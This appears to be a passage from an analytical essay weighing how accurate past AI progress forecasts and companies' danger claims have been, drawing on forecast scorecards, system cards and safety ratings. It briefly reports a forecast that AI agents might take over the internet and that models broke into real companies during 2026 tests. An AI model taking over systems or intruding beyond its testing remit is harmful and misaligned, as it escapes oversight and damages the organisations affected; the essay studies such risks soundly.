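Many danger claims are about future models, so the accuracy of past forecasts is relevant. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months. Todd found that professional-level forecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. What they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

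Todd gives examples of how far the other forecasts missed. In a late 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

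Optimists do worse on other scorecards. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted four misses among five settled forecasts, including Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss.

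In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress, which they had written outside the AI companies. They first estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. At that rate, something they expected in 12 months would take 16.

Todd's rough rule is that what executives forecast takes one to three times as long as they say. In September 2026, Amodei feared that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under the rule, that range becomes 6 to 36 months, or March 2027 to September 2029. But the rule comes from forecasts of technical progress, and a takeover would also depend on what attackers and defenders did.

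Danger is harder to forecast than test scores. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps of a large biological attack. He was right to expect rapid progress, since models now beat experts on many written biology tests. But a laboratory trial two years after his testimony found no clear increase in what novices could complete with AI help. The trial doesn't settle whether his forecast had come true by July 2026, because models had improved again by then.

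### Where each kind of error appears

The direction of error seems to depend partly on where a company makes its claim.

| Where the claim appears | Usual direction of error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Press statements and summaries | Too alarming | Anthropic's web summary of the espionage case dropped qualifications from the full report, and Kaplan's remarks on Opus 4 were more alarming than the system card |
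| Executives' forecasts | Slightly too early | Todd found that events predicted within six months took six to 18 |
| System cards | Too reassuring until mid-2025, mixed since | Stein-Perlman found weak elicitation and unexplained conclusions, but Mythos later rated many software flaws too severely |
| Safety framework ratings | Possibly too low until mid-2025, more cautious since | OpenAI rated o3 below High despite expert-level scores, while Anthropic tightened safeguards for Opus 4 with a trial result inside its own limit |

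The evidence on press statements is the most vulnerable to selection bias, because reporters and critics look for exaggeration in them. Todd's evidence on forecasts is better, because he also included predictions that turned out too low.

At least until mid-2025, developers probably gave their models more reassuring ratings than alarming ones, so they may have understated danger more often even if their alarming ratings were less reliable. Suppose a company releases six models a year and rates each one for three dangers. If 16 of the 18 ratings are reassuring and a quarter of those are wrong, the company understates danger four times. If the other two are alarming and half of those are wrong, it overstates danger once. The real error rates are unknown, and since mid-2025 companies have become more willing to say that a model may be dangerous.

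The errors also differ between kinds of danger. In biology, written tests have tended to make models look more dangerous than they proved in the laboratory, while weak elicitation has had the opposite effect. The overstatement probably mattered more for claims about novices in 2025, though nobody has measured the newer models in the same way.

Outsiders can check claims about hacking much faster, by running an exploit or asking a program's maintainers about a flaw. Anthropic exaggerated some details in its announcements about the espionage campaign and Mythos. But several developers also failed to foresee that their models would break into real companies during tests in 2026, and underestimating that danger was a more serious error than the exaggeration.

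The clearest example in AI research is the understatement METR saw in Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026. Outsiders can check such a report only if the company shows them its internal records, so errors in this area are the least likely to come to light.
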